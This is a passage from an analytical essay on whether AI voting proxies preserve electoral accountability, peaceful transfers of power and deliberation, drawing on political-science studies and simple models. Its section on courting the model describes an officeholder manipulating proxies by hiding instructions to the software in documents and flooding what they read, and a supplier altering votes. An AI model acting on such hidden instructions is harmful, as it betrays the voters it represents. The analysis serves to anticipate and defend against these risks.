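Fearon doubts that voters mainly use elections to punish. He argues that they try to pick good types, meaning able, honest people who want roughly what the voters want. Many voters favour term limits, for instance, which would be strange if the threat of defeat kept politicians honest. In theory, the threat to punish is also hard to carry out, because by election day the misconduct is in the past, and a voter who thinks the incumbent even slightly better than the challenger has reason to keep her whatever she did. Ferejohn's voters can carry out their threat only because his candidates are all identical, so they lose nothing by replacing one with another.

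Voters who choose the better candidate can still discipline a mayor, because her conduct is evidence of her character. Suppose 40% of potential mayors are honest and always behave well, while the dishonest ones behave well in their first term half the time, to win a second. After a clean first term, the probability that a mayor is honest is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or about 57%. A random challenger has only a 40% chance of being honest, so voters reelect the mayor. Dishonest mayors know this, so those facing a small enough temptation behave well too.

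Proxies could be good at choosing officeholders and useless for disciplining them. A proxy that infers what kind of mayor a candidate would be from things that don't change, such as party, career and speaking style, may pick able mayors but give the one in office no reason to behave well. A proxy could also solve the problem of threats that voters won't carry out. An owner might instruct hers in January to vote against any mayor whose accounts the auditor rejects, and the software would do so in November, when she might have forgiven him. She could cancel the instruction, so the threat is credible only to the extent that she is willing to leave it in place. This seems to me a better argument for proxies than most of those their proponents make, but it requires owners to write rules about conduct as well as list the policies they like.

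### Evidence that the threat works

Term limits help test whether the prospect of reelection restrains officeholders, because they remove that incentive and leave nearly everything else in place. Brazil has let mayors run for a second consecutive term since 2000, but not for a third. In 2003 its federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) coded the audit reports for 476 municipalities, counting rigged procurement, diverted funds and inflated invoices. Under first-term mayors, 5.5% of the audited money was lost to corruption, compared with 7.4% under second-term mayors. After adjusting for differences between the places and the mayors, Ferraz and Finan estimated that first-term mayors lost 27% less to corruption than second-term mayors, or about $55,000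 less per municipality.

Second-term mayors differ from first-term mayors in other ways, most obviously in having already won re-election. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared them with first-term mayors who went on to win the next election, and found the same gap. They also checked violations that voters would hardly notice, such as badly stored medicine or a contract that had too few bidders but was carried out. They expected the prospect of re-election to matter less for these violations, and found that it did.

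The gap was larger where elections were competitive, which suggests that first-term mayors with a comfortable lead could steal more and still expect to win re-election. Loyal proxies would produce similar conditions everywhere, because they would give an incumbent a bloc of votes that hardly depends on her conduct.

Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, studied US state governors from 1950 to 1986. When a governor could not run again, taxes and spending changed, but only if the governor was a Democrat. State income also fell. When Besley and Case extended the data into the 1990s, the effect had faded.

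Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose offer an explanation in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (2011). In the earlier period, most term-limited governors could serve only one term. Many states later allowed two, so governors in their final term had already been reelected, and voters had removed some of the worst. To isolate the incentive of reelection, the paper compares governors in the same term, only some of whom could run again. To isolate competence, including experience, it compares governors who could not run again but were in different terms. Growth was higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower, under governors who could run again and under those in later terms. The two effects were of similar size. If this carries over to AI voting proxies, those that selected good candidates but ignored conduct in office would lose roughly half of what elections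 contribute to good government.

### Whether voters notice

For the threat to work, some voters must react to what officeholders do. Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019) tested this in coordinated trials known as Metaketa I, reported in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*. Within two months of an election, research teams in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda gave randomly chosen voters facts about their incumbent's performance by flyer, text message or video. In Brazil, for example, voters learned whether an auditor had rejected the mayor's accounts. The six completed trials covered 24,007 observations.

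Good news raised the incumbent's vote by 0.6 percentage points and bad news raised it by 0.4, but neither effect is distinguishable from zero. The information did not change what people thought of politicians' honesty or effort either. Before the trials, voters' beliefs about their politicians were almost uncorrelated with the official record (0.05). Good news seemed to work better when people heard it in public and knew their neighbours had heard it too, but most of that effect came from one country.

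These results are less damaging to accountability than they first appear. The trials were likely to detect a change only if about 5 voters in 100 switched, and the plausible effects of bad news include a loss of up to 2.8 points. In the mayor's race, a loss of that size would cut her chance of winning from 60% to about 33%, which is enough to keep her honest. Officeholders may also act before voters do. Diaz (2023) argues that when monitoring increased, Brazilian mayors cut spending to avoid punishment at the polls.

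The trials point to a conflict between making proxies accurate and using them to hold officeholders accountable. Software can read every audit report, so proxies could react to the record far more than people do. But if most owners would have ignored a report, a proxy that reacts to it is no longer predicting their votes. The proxies in the table's last row keep the mayor honest by voting differently from how their owners would have voted. Accurate proxies would copy their owners' inattention as well as their opinions. Owners could ask for proxies that follow the record, but the town would then be choosing a new way of voting and should debate it as one.

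A town can measure how much its proxies respond to a failed audit by giving each one two files on the mayor, identical except that one includes the audit, and counting the votes that change. In the example, fewer than about two changes in a hundred would be too few to deter her from taking the money. Measuring this in people is much harder, as the size of the Metaketa trials shows, so nobody may know whether the proxies are more or less responsive than the voters they replace.

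### Sharks

Another worry is that voters punish or reward officeholders for the wrong things. Sharks killed several swimmers off New Jersey in the summer of 1916, a few months before President Woodrow Wilson stood for re-election. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels estimated that the attacks reduced his vote by more than 3 points in the affected counties, according to Salon (2022). They called this blind retrospection, because no president could have stopped the sharks. LegBranch's *How do electoral incentives affect legislator behavior?* quotes their broader view that election results are "essentially random choices among the available parties".

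Fowler and Hall collected data on every fatal shark attack in US history and county results for presidential elections from 1872 to 2012, and found no systematic effect (*Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, 2018). Achen and Bartels's New Jersey result shrank when Fowler and Hall used other reasonable methods or corrected errors in the town data. They also ran the original analysis on places and years without any attacks, and it often produced effects just as large. Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?* reports that, based on these tests, the probability of getting such a result by chance is about 32%, not the 1% Achen and Bartels had reported.

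Achen and Bartels replied that they had never claimed that shark attacks in general move presidential elections, only that the 1916 attacks did, in towns that depended on summer visitors. Southern Fried Science's *How the summer of sharks reshaped our understanding of US presidential elections* describes a rough consensus, after years of exchanges, that the 1916 attacks probably had some effect and that shark attacks usually have none. Researchers are still arguing about it, and *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) returns to the attacks and the tourism they damaged. Fowler and Hall have the stronger argument about voters in general.

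Even if voters punished officeholders for events outside their control as much as Achen and Bartels think, the effect on conduct might be modest. Suppose an honest mayor has a 60% chance of re-election and a dishonest one has a 30% chance, and a shark attack lowers both by 10 points. Honesty still improves a mayor's chances by 30 points. The town may lose a good mayor, which is a failure of selection, but her successor has the same reason to behave. Proxies that ignored shark attacks and bad weather would therefore mainly help voters choose better people. Loyal proxies would also ignore shark attacks, along with almost everything else.

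### When better information makes things worse

The mayor will not necessarily behave better if proxies know more about her. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita 2014) uses a series of formal models to show that politicians adjust to what voters know, and can do so for the worse.

It can happen, for example, when a mayor works hard partly to impress voters who are unsure how able she is and will take good results as a sign of ability. Suppose proxies study her whole career and determine how able she is. If they conclude that she is able, they re-elect her 85% of the time after an honest term and 75% after a dishonest one. If they conclude that she is not, they re-elect her 25% and 15% of the time. Either way, honesty raises her chance of re-election by only 10 points, an incentive worth 9, so she steals the 20. The town gets more able mayors, but they steal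 more. Whether the town is better off depends on how much ability varies between candidates, and a town with several competent people running has little to gain from better selection.

Information about officials' actions can also do harm where information about results would not. Maskin and Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge* shows that the need for re-election can make officials pander to public opinion and give too little weight to minorities. If a mayor knows that closing a half-empty school is right, but also that proxies will count it against her the same afternoon, she has a strong reason to keep it open. The voters in Ferejohn's model see only results, so they would at least give her until the election to prove her point.

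Electoral discipline can also hide bad politicians. Smart and Sturm (2008) find that term limits can leave voters better off, because officeholders with less to gain from staying in office act more as they want to, which lets voters see whom they have elected. Proxies that monitored a dishonest mayor perfectly might keep her behaving well until her last term, when they could no longer punish her at the polls.

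### Courting the model

With human voters, the easiest way for the mayor to look good is sometimes to govern well. With proxies, she could instead tailor her messages to the software. She could run the same commercial model that the proxies use, test many versions of a press release on it, and publish the one that wins the most votes. Kennedy's advisers did something similar with Simulmatics in 1960, but people cast the actual votes, so a message that worked only on the simulation would have failed in November. When proxies cast the votes, the election no longer provides that check.

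She could also change what the proxies read. Her office writes much of the record of her term, and it could phrase reports to suit automatic summaries, flood the web with flattering pages, or hide instructions to the software in a document that no person will open. Or she could pressure the company that built the proxies, which decides how they weigh a failed audit and when they next update. AI Frontiers lists hacking and bias towards that company among the dangers, but an officeholder also has a motive that an ordinary hacker lacks and official power over the company.

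Under the earlier condition, honest conduct is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54 to the mayor. Stealing is worth 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 47, so she stays honest. Now suppose that by spending 3 on managing what the proxies read, she can raise her chance of re-election after stealing from 30% to 55%. Stealing is then worth 20 − 3 + 49.5 = 66.5, so she steals. This can happen even if the proxies matched their owners perfectly in every election before she learned how to influence them.

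Politicians manipulate human voters too, and a lot of campaign spending is meant only to do that. But people differ, so a message that fools one household can annoy the next. Claude's answers hardly varied when Qi and colleagues repeated their questions, and that consistency lets a campaign know in advance that a trick will work. Hidalgo's open marketplace of algorithms would help, though less if most of the products run on the same two or three models.

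Voters have evidence about a mayor that is hard to fake, such as the condition of the roads they drive on. A proxy knows about a pothole only if somebody writes about it or the voter it represents mentions it. In Ferejohn's model, voters' own experience of results is the only thing that disciplines the officeholder.

### What changes with each degree of delegation

Forecasting for others leaves every vote with its voter, but it can still weaken officeholders' incentive to behave well by showing them how much they can get away with. Suppose misconduct would lower a mayor's chance of re-election by 10 points in half of a country's towns and by 50 points in the other half, and no mayor knows which kind of town she governs. Each expects to lose 30 points, so her incentive is 27, and all of them resist the rent of 20. With a good forecast, half of them learn that they would lose only 10 points,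 and those mayors take the money. Forecasts can also do good, since a mayor who learns in March that residents are furious about the buses has time to improve the service.

Advising voters is the most promising use of AI here. When a user is choosing a candidate, an adviser could point out that the incumbent failed an audit, which is later and more personal than a flyer. The Metaketa results suggest that the effects would be small, but small effects are enough when three voters in a hundred can decide the outcome. But an adviser that only matches policy positions will leave out the audit and recommend a corrupt incumbent whose views the user shares.

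If a proxy casts a ballot only after the voter confirms it, officeholders still face most of the threat of being voted out, as long as angry voters check the ballot. People furious about the road contract are more likely than others to open the app and change their vote, and they are the ones the mayor has to worry about. But voters who would have noticed the scandal only while deciding how to vote will now approve their usual choice. A confirmation screen that listed the main findings about the incumbent since the last election would lead some of them to reconsider.

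The gap is likely to narrow most when proxies have standing authority. Schneier and Sanders would have the proxy ask its owner when her past behaviour leaves her position unclear. If she has backed the mayor's party for twenty years, her position looks clear, so the proxy would not ask her even in the year when she would have withdrawn her support. Park and colleagues found that simulated people follow their ideology more closely than real people do, which also suggests that proxies may miss such changes. A better rule would require the proxy to consult its owner whenever something important changes in the officeholder's record, such as an indictment or a rejected set of accounts, however clear her politics seem.

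If predictions replace ballots, Fearon's second condition fails because citizens can no longer punish the mayor. Whoever maintains the model has that power instead, and that may be an official she appointed. Without real votes to train on, the model also has no way to detect that the town has turned against her.

Hidalgo proposes replacing politicians with bots that vote on bills, but someone would still have to carry out the laws. Ferraz and Finan report that in the Brazilian town of Itapetinga, the federal government paid for school lunches, and officials posted each call for bids one hour before the deadline. Only a firm owned by the mayor's brother ever bid in time. Even if perfectly faithful proxies had voted for the lunches, the money would still have gone to his firm. A country that adopted Hidalgo's scheme would still need to elect the people who sign the contracts, and to prevent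 proxies from casting votes in those elections on standing authority.

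## Check that governments can still be removed peacefully

Elections give a town a peaceful way to remove its mayor every four years. That is a good reason to hold them even if the pessimists about accountability are right, and voters notice so little that the mayor has no reason to salt the roads or keep her brother out of the school lunch program.

### The minimal defence

The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought elections could offer little more than a peaceful way to change governments. On the usual theory, the people hold opinions on every question and elect representatives to carry them out. Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that voters instead produce a government, which then decides the questions. He defined democracy as a system in which politicians win the power to make decisions through "a competitive struggle for the people's vote". He counted removing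 a government as part of producing one, because voters can normally control their leaders only by refusing to re-elect them.

Under Schumpeter's definition, popularity does not make a government democratic. He imagines a king who appoints the ministers himself and whose subjects like him so much that they would vote against any change. The country is still not a democracy, because nobody can compete with the king for office. The same could be true of a state that replaced ballots with predictions. Even if its software correctly predicted that 70% of citizens approve of the government, the state would not be a democracy unless a rival could stand for election and take office by winning.

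In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, an article for *The Economist*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1988) asks how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. He thought political thinkers since Plato had been wrong to ask "Who should rule?" instead. The simplest way to make rulers removable is to let a majority vote dismiss the government. He says only that nobody has invented a better procedure, not that majorities are usually right.

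This led Popper to oppose proportional representation, which gives parties seats in proportion to their votes, even though it reflects opinion more exactly. A ruling party that loses its majority can find a small partner and stay in power, so the voters dismiss nobody. He wanted election day to be a "Day of Judgment" on the government. He probably overstated the case, since Sweden and the Netherlands have used proportional representation for about a century and their governments do leave office. But supporters of AI voting proxies, like supporters of proportional representation, promise to reflect more exactly what people want, and it is fair to ask whether that helps voters remove a government.

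### Peace by coin toss

Popper's answer doesn't explain why a defeated government leaves office when it still commands the police and the army. Adam Przeworski, a political scientist at New York University, explains this in two steps, the first of which involves no voters. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), he imagines that a coin toss, not necessarily a fair one, decides at the end of each term whether the ruler stays. The ruler has no reason to govern well, because nothing she does affects the coin. Yet both sides may prefer the coin to a fight, because each expects to get a turn. Losers who rebel give up their chance of taking office peacefully later, and a winner who refuses to toss again provokes a rebellion.

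Let x be the share of the benefits of government that goes to whoever is in office, and e the incumbent's chance of winning the next toss. R is what a side can expect from fighting (a different quantity from the mayor's rent). If δ discounts each later term, being in office is worth W and being out of it is worth L:

W = x + δ[eW + (1 − e)L]

L = (1 − x) + δ[eL + (1 − e)W]

The peace holds if W and L are both larger than what that side would get by fighting.

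If x = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, adding the equations gives W + L = 10, and subtracting them gives W − L = 0.4 / (1 − 0.9(2e − 1)). If the incumbent has a 60% chance of winning again (e = 0.6), W − L is 0.49 and the loser's position, L, is worth 4.76. If she has a 95% chance, L falls to 3.95. Suppose rebellion is worth 4.2 to the losers, because it gives them an even chance of taking everything but the fighting destroys 16% of it. They then rebel only if e is above about 0.92, so they wait quietly at e = 0.6 and rebel at e = 0.95.

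The more winners take, the greater their risk of losing must be for losers to accept defeat. If x rises to 0.9, losers accept defeat only while e is below about 0.78, but if x falls to 0.6, they accept it until e is almost 0.99. Przeworski, Rivero and Xi (2015), in *Elections as a conflict processing mechanism*, reach a similar result, which also depends on the balance of military force. The more policy changes with the winner, the less certain incumbents can be of victory if everyone is to respect the outcome. *How Democracy Works*, a chapter in Przeworski's 2019 book *Crises of Democracy*, adds that people may lose interest in voting if nothing changes whoever wins.

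Przeworski argues that two sides who know their own strength can't replace the coin toss by dividing the benefits in proportion, because no agreement can cover everything a government will have to decide. If one side permanently held the power to decide what the agreement left out, it would use that power to grow stronger and then break the agreement. So the sides settle what they can in advance and take turns deciding the rest. Fearon, in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006), replies that elections are "bizarrely elaborate and ineffectual" if they only randomise. A real coin would cost less, and the two sides could set its odds to match their strength.

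### What votes add to a coin

Przeworski's second step is that votes carry information. He describes voting as "flexing muscles". When people are about equally strong and equally armed, the side with more votes is also likely to win a war. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet thought societies had adopted majority rule to put authority where the force was. Losers learn from an election how many people they would have to fight, and winners learn how many would resist if they took too much or cancelled the next election. Dictators have to use secret police to find this out. Przeworski rejects the view that people obey a result because they took part in the vote, and says he knows of no evidence for it.

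Przeworski concedes that votes no longer indicate each side's military strength once wars are fought by professionals with advanced equipment. Automated police and armies would weaken the link between votes and strength further. Votes still show who is angry, and about what. Laurent-Lucchetti, Rohner and Thoenig argue in *Ethnic Conflicts and the Informational Dividend of Democracy* that such information can prevent a war. In their model, ethnic groups bargain over a country's wealth. No group knows how strongly another group's members identify with their own group, so each may misjudge how many fighters the other could raise. A free election shows how many people each group can mobilise, and the groups can bargain on that basis.

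Fearon thinks the most important information is what citizens learn about one another. In his model, each citizen knows how the government has treated her but not how it has treated everyone else, and a protest can unseat the ruler only if enough people join. Someone who protests alone ends up worse off, and the ruler stays. Everyone learns an election result at the same time, so if a ruler loses and refuses to leave, each citizen can expect the others to protest. The election date also matters by itself, because the whole country can see if no election is held that day.

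Narrow results are the hardest to enforce this way. Little, Tucker and LaGatta (2013), in *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power*, treat an election only as a public signal of the incumbent's popularity. They find that citizens can enforce the rules in a close race if the result shows very accurately what other people want.

Susskind's essay considers machines that vote thousands of times a day. Such a system has no election day. If the government quietly froze the software, citizens would have no agreed moment to notice, and a coup would look much like a slow decline in the service. A country that wanted continuous machine voting would do well to keep a fixed date on which the result decides who governs.

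### How often governments have left

In most of the world, the peaceful removal of governments is recent. Przeworski (2014), in *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states*, examined about 3,000 elections since 1788. As of 2008, 68 countries, including China and Russia, had never had an election that peacefully transferred power between parties. In countries that had, the first transfer took nine elections on average, the second took 3.4 more and the third another 2.3.

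He attributes the pattern to trust. Before the first handover, an incumbent has to guess what her opponents will do to her if she loses. Przeworski once told a reformer in Poland's communist party that it would lose a competitive election, and the man answered that what mattered was "what we would lose". After one party has stepped down and survived, the other has less to fear from losing.

Each handover also made it less likely that a coup, a civil war or some other constitutional breakdown would end the run of elections. Germany's elections broke down in 1933 after three handovers and Chile's in 1973 after five. No country's elections broke down after more than six handovers, or nine if France's collapse in 1940 counts.

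Wealth, rather than habit, probably explains some of this, since rich countries keep their democracies longer and so have time for more handovers. In the 1999 essay, Przeworski reports that a democracy with an income per head under $1,000 had an expected life of about eight years, while none had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976 ($6,055, in 1985 dollars). Democracies were also more likely to fall when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature, and they lasted longest when the head of government changed every two to five years.

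Newer data are gloomier. SweDev's *V-Dem Democracy Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the best-known annual survey of political regimes, reports that autocracies outnumbered democracies at the end of 2025 and that about 7% of the world's people lived in liberal democracies. But voters can keep the power to remove a government even after their country stops being a liberal democracy, as in Hungary. Hungary was well above Przeworski's income line, and its governments had changed hands at four elections by 2010, when Viktor Orbán returned to office. He then governed for 16 years. *Breaking the Spell* (2026), an analysis by campaigners against authoritarianism, calls his government one of Europe's most entrenched elected authoritarian systems.

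Orbán lost in April 2026. His party, Fidesz, fell from 54.13% of the vote to 36.7% in one term, while Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 55.3%. Within days, the parties were arguing about which songs to sing when the new parliament opened (Enyedi, 2026, *Péter Magyar Defeated Orbán on Nationalist Ground*). In June, Fidesz re-elected Orbán as its leader, although former loyalists had pressed him to quit politics (Jutarnji list, 2026, *Orban se nakon sloma vratio u velikom stilu*). He promised never to give up. Orbán is doing what Przeworski predicts in his first step, staying in politics to try to win next time.

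The new government has also set up an agency to recover assets and opened corruption investigations. These may be fully justified, but they make losing office worse, which was the Polish reformer's worry. Tisza has 141 of the 199 seats, more than the two-thirds that Przeworski found dangerous.

### Proxies that remember the last election

Proxies that had learned only from Hungarians' votes in 2022 would have kept Orbán in office. They could not have learned to vote for Tisza, which did not stand that year. Tisza's majority came partly from disillusioned Fidesz supporters and people who had not voted before, and Magyar reached them by visiting more than 700 towns and villages. A proxy could have picked up the change by talking to its owner in the spring of 2026, but one set up in 2023 and forgotten would probably have missed it.

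Anyone proposing proxies for national elections should therefore test them on elections that removed a long-serving government. The testers would take a model trained before the vote, give it what was known about each voter a year or two earlier, and check whether the proxies vote the government out. A good average score across ordinary elections would not show that proxies can do this, because in most elections most people vote as they did last time.

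Stable predictions can make a government harder to remove, even if they aren't biased towards it. Suppose a ruling party is in the mayor's position, with an expected 51% of the vote and a 60% chance of winning. If proxies react less to events than people do, the party's share will vary less, and its chance of winning will rise above 60% even though its expected share is still 51%.

Przeworski's model gives the advantage to whoever is in office, so an opposition that wins an election gains it. Proxies that stayed attached to their owners' old party would instead give one party a permanent advantage. The losers then get 0.3 in the current term and an average of 0.7 − 0.4p in each later one, where p is the ruling party's chance of winning each election. The later terms have a discounted weight of 9, so waiting is worth 0.3 + 9 × (0.7 − 0.4p). That falls to 4.2, the value of rebelling, when p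 reaches two-thirds.

| Typical variation around 51% | Ruling party's chance of winning | Losers' value of waiting if the advantage goes with office | Losers' value of waiting if one party keeps the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 60% | 4.76 | 4.44 |
| 2 points | 69% | 4.69 | 4.11 |
| 1 point | 84% | 4.48 | 3.57 |
| Half a point | 98% | 3.58 | 3.08 |

In the last column, cutting the variation from 4 points to 2 makes rebellion worth more than waiting. Most rich countries would not have a civil war over this, because fighting would cost far more than 16% of what there is to share. Their oppositions would be more likely to boycott elections or protest in the streets.

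Proxies could also raise the stakes of losing. *How Democracy Works* argues that conflicts are harder to settle when the same people face each other on every issue, because someone who loses on taxes can't make up for it by winning on abortion. If proxies that vote on bills exaggerate partisanship as Park and colleagues' simulated people did, a minority that now wins some votes would lose nearly all of them. According to data the chapter cites, riots in democracies are more frequent both where the legislature passes everything the government proposes and where it passes very little.

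### When everyone knows who will win

Przeworski thinks elections keep the peace largely by giving losers hope. Americans appalled by the 2000 result could look forward to 2004, and then to 2008, when Barack Obama won. Accurate election forecasts might seem to take that hope away.

In the model, a forecast of a single election does little damage. With e at 0.6, losers who know they will lose the next election still value waiting at 4.58. The value falls below 4.2, to 4.15, only if they know they will lose the next four. Software that reads today's preferences cannot predict that, because it cannot foresee what will happen over the next sixteen years or what people will think about it. Standing predictions that decide elections threaten losers' hope of winning later much more than forecasts that only describe elections.

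Forecasts could even prevent some violence. According to *How Democracy Works*, many groups that refuse to accept an election result do so because it surprised them. A group takes part because it expects to gain something, then finds that it has lost and that the result is worse for it than fighting. If it had known this beforehand, it might have bargained for a guarantee.

The greater risk is that incumbents could use a forecast to avoid losing power. In early 1992 the Algerian authorities cancelled the second round of a parliamentary election because the first round had publicly shown that the Islamists were likely to win. A ruler with a good model of the electorate could know the likely result a year ahead, when she could still change the rules with little protest.

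Some such changes look democratic. Przeworski (2024), in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, gives the example of votes for citizens living abroad. Silvio Berlusconi introduced them in Italy in 2006, and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan made them easier to cast in Turkey in 2014. Both leaders cited political rights, but apparently wanted to gain votes. The new voters hurt Berlusconi, while Turks in Germany reliably supported Erdoğan. With simulated voters, Berlusconi could have checked beforehand how citizens abroad would vote. Proxies for people who do not vote would offer the same opportunity on a larger scale. A government could find out how the proxies of habitual abstainers would vote, then enrol every abstainer by default in the name of inclusion.

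### What a vote shows when software casts it

Someone who takes an hour off work to vote against the government shows that she cares enough to give up that hour. Voting through an AI proxy takes no effort, so the vote may accurately record its owner's opinion and still be weak evidence of what she would do if the government refused to leave.

A government might win by 52 votes to 48 in a country of 100 voters, with proxies on standing authority casting 30 of its votes and 10 of the opposition's for owners who have not opened the app in a year. Only 22 people would then have taken some trouble to support the government, while 38 would have taken some trouble to oppose it. The opposition might conclude that it would win a confrontation despite losing the vote. The count would then no longer indicate which side would win a confrontation, which is its role in Przeworski's second step.

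Electoral officials could publish how many votes people had confirmed and how many the software had cast alone. Both sides would then know how much confirmed support each had, but in the example the figures would encourage the losers to rebel. If the figures were kept secret, both sides would have to guess, and in Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues' model, wrong guesses lead ethnic groups to war. The problem does not arise if the software casts nothing until its owner approves, provided she does more than tap once a year.

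Postal voting has already made it easier to vote, and nobody has shown that postal votes weaken a result in this way. Using elections to gauge who would win a fight can also be unfair to the poor. Fearon works through a version of Przeworski's argument with a rich party and a poor one. If a fight would destroy a fifth of the benefits and the rich would win it 80% of the time, the rich accept elections only if they expect to win at least 64% of them. Proxies for poor people who seldom vote might lower the rich party's chance of winning to 50%, and in the model the rich would then prefer a coup. The same objection could have been made to giving workers the vote, a change now welcomed in most countries that made it. The argument therefore supports watching the army while extending representation, but it is a poor reason not to extend it.

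### The case for peace without voters

In Przeworski's first step, a coin toss can keep the peace if both sides accept the rule in advance, each has a real chance of winning, there is a limit on what the winner can take, and both are confident that the next round will happen. A system that replaced ballots with predictions could meet all of these conditions, since none of them requires a person to vote. It would even improve on the coin, because it would usually pick the side with more support and leave fewer people wanting to rebel. Peaceful removal may be the function of elections that least needs human voters, so it is odd that proponents of proxies say so little about it.

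But anyone can watch a coin land, and a coin needs no maintenance and favors no candidate. Proxies need new data and new versions, and each update may change e. In one version of Przeworski's model, the incumbent can manipulate e as she likes, and she holds back only because the losers would rebel if she went too far. To do that, they must be able to see what she has done. Letting outsiders check the count is therefore even more important to peace with proxies than with paper ballots, where the parties can at least send their own people to watch the count.

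The evidence on handovers also comes entirely from elections in which people voted. Incumbents in old democracies leave because they have seen others leave after the same kind of defeat. No national government has lost power in an election where AI proxies cast the votes, and it is unclear whether the habit of leaving would carry over. If it did not, a country with a century of peaceful handovers might face a risk closer to that of a country attempting its first.

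### Who could refuse the result

An incumbent who wants to stay in office has a better excuse when proxies cast the votes. After an ordinary election she has to allege fraud or a botched count, but with proxies she can truthfully point to errors. In a country of 5 million voters, proxies that are right 85% of the time get 750,000 votes wrong at every election, which is more than the margin in most close races. The errors may largely cancel out, but it is hard to convince a crowd of that, and Little and colleagues' result suggests that doubts about the count do the most harm in close races.

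Losers could use the same excuse, and they already reject results often. GPS Daily's *Disputed elections becoming a global phenomenon* reports on a study by International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that monitors elections. The study found that a losing candidate or party rejected the result of one in five elections between mid-2020 and mid-2024, and that opposition parties boycotted one in ten. Some of these protests were justified. In Venezuela in 2024, the opposition disputed President Nicolás Maduro's declared victory by publishing tally sheets that its witnesses had collected from polling stations. A defeated candidate who had only a software company's word for the result would have no similar evidence to publish, so it would be harder to tell honest complaints from dishonest ones.

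Proxies add a third party that could refuse to accept the result, the supplier. If one company runs the proxies of 30% of voters and the government is ahead by 51 to 49, the company can reverse the result by changing slightly more than one in thirty of its clients' votes. Less obviously, it could postpone an update until after the election or suspend the service on election day, citing a "security problem". The coin-toss argument doesn't cover the company. The government and the opposition restrain each other because each can rebel and each hopes for a turn in office, but the company isn't waiting for a turn, and voters cannot dismiss it.

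A company has licences and customers to lose, so courts and competitors may restrain it in ordinary years. They are less likely to do so when the government that grants the licences also gains from the failure. The best protection is the ability to hold the election without the company. A country where people confirm each vote could go back to paper in a few weeks if it has kept its polling stations, its electoral roll and enough people who know how to count votes, but a country that abolished ballots ten years ago could not.

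The political theorist Samuel Bagg defends democracy as the system least open to capture by one group. Ordinary bureaucracies also serve narrow interests, but he argues in *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power* that in a democracy they are "always only an election away from recovery". Officials who choose their own successors pass on their blind spots and interests, and the people harmed can only hope that those officials will give up power. An agency that trained each new voting model on the last one's predictions would be choosing its successors much as these officials do, and citizens would need an election it did not run to remove it.

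## Check that people still form views by discussing them

Many democratic theorists believe, as Eubanks does, that people form some of their preferences in the course of politics. If they are right, a proxy trained on a voter's past views may have to predict a preference the voter has not yet formed.

### How politics makes preferences

John Stuart Mill thought that taking part in public business improved people. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he describes a citizen who serves on a jury or in a parish office and has "to weigh interests not his own". Mill counted this improvement as a benefit in itself, in addition to any better decisions it led to.

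The political theorist Jon Elster (1986) compared a market with a public meeting. Nobody asks a shopper to justify her choice, because it mostly affects her, but a vote affects everyone, so a voter's neighbours can ask for her reasons. If she opposes a bypass because it would lower the price of her house, she will find that hard to say in a packed hall. She has to find a reason that other people could accept, and after defending it for a few weeks she may come to believe it.

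The French political theorist Bernard Manin argued in 1987 that people come to politics with incomplete and partly conflicting wishes, and learn what they want by hearing arguments. On his account, a decision's legitimacy comes from the process in which citizens formed their wills, whatever wishes they started with. In a later essay, he adds that arguing for and against a proposal makes the choice easier to understand and treats the minority with respect. In *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, Cohen (1989) expects democratic politics to shape citizens' identities and interests so that they can form a shared idea of the public good.

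*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) explains that the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas divides democratic deliberation into two tracks. In cafés, unions and newspapers, people raise problems and try out arguments without having to decide anything. Parliaments, courts and agencies then turn the resulting opinion into law and have to justify it in public. A proxy that votes on bills works on the second track but depends on the first for its opinions.

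The man who changed his mind about the hospital merger between March and June had no June opinion in March for software to find, though a good model could still have guessed it. If 1,000 undecided residents each had a 60% chance of ending up against the merger, and each decided independently, a model could forecast the total closely without being able to predict any one vote. But voters respond to the same events. One report by the hospital's surgeons could move 200 of them the same way and put the forecast off by 200 votes. And if proxies had been going to settle the merger in March, the surgeons would have had little reason to write the report.

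Lechterman objects that both Hidalgo's bots and Susskind's data democracy neglect public debate. He says that exchanging reasons is how people separate their impulses and prejudices from what they want on reflection.

Revel and Pénigaud argue that even settled preferences do not add up to a single will of the people. Suppose four voters rank three options in the order A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, B, A. Option A has the most first places, four out of seven. But if each first place earns two points and each second place one, B beats A by 9 points to 8. Polls, elections and AI summaries each give one reasonable account of what people want. Treating any of these accounts as exact is dangerous because its owner can then accuse opponents of resisting their own will. Elected governments also claim to speak for the people, but the next election gives their opponents a chance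 to prove them wrong.

### Doubts about discussion

These theories describe citizens who reason their way to opinions, but survey researchers have had trouble finding many people who do. In 1964 the American political scientist Philip Converse reported on surveys in which the same people answered the same policy questions every two years. Many answers changed almost at random. He concluded that much of the public had no real opinion on those questions and picked an answer because an interviewer asked for one. Christopher Achen, who co-wrote the shark study, replied in 1975 that vague questions caused much of the instability.

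Converse's finding is also a problem for proxies. A person who answers at random will probably answer differently next time, but software trained on the first answer will repeat it in every vote.

Other researchers have found that voters take their opinions from their parties. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used surveys that had interviewed the same people several times, and found that they mostly chose a politician first and adopted that politician's policies afterwards. Geoffrey Cohen (2003) described a welfare plan to American students, varying both its generosity and the party that backed it. The students followed their party, even when liberals had to support a harsh plan or conservatives a generous one, and they thought the plan's content had persuaded them.

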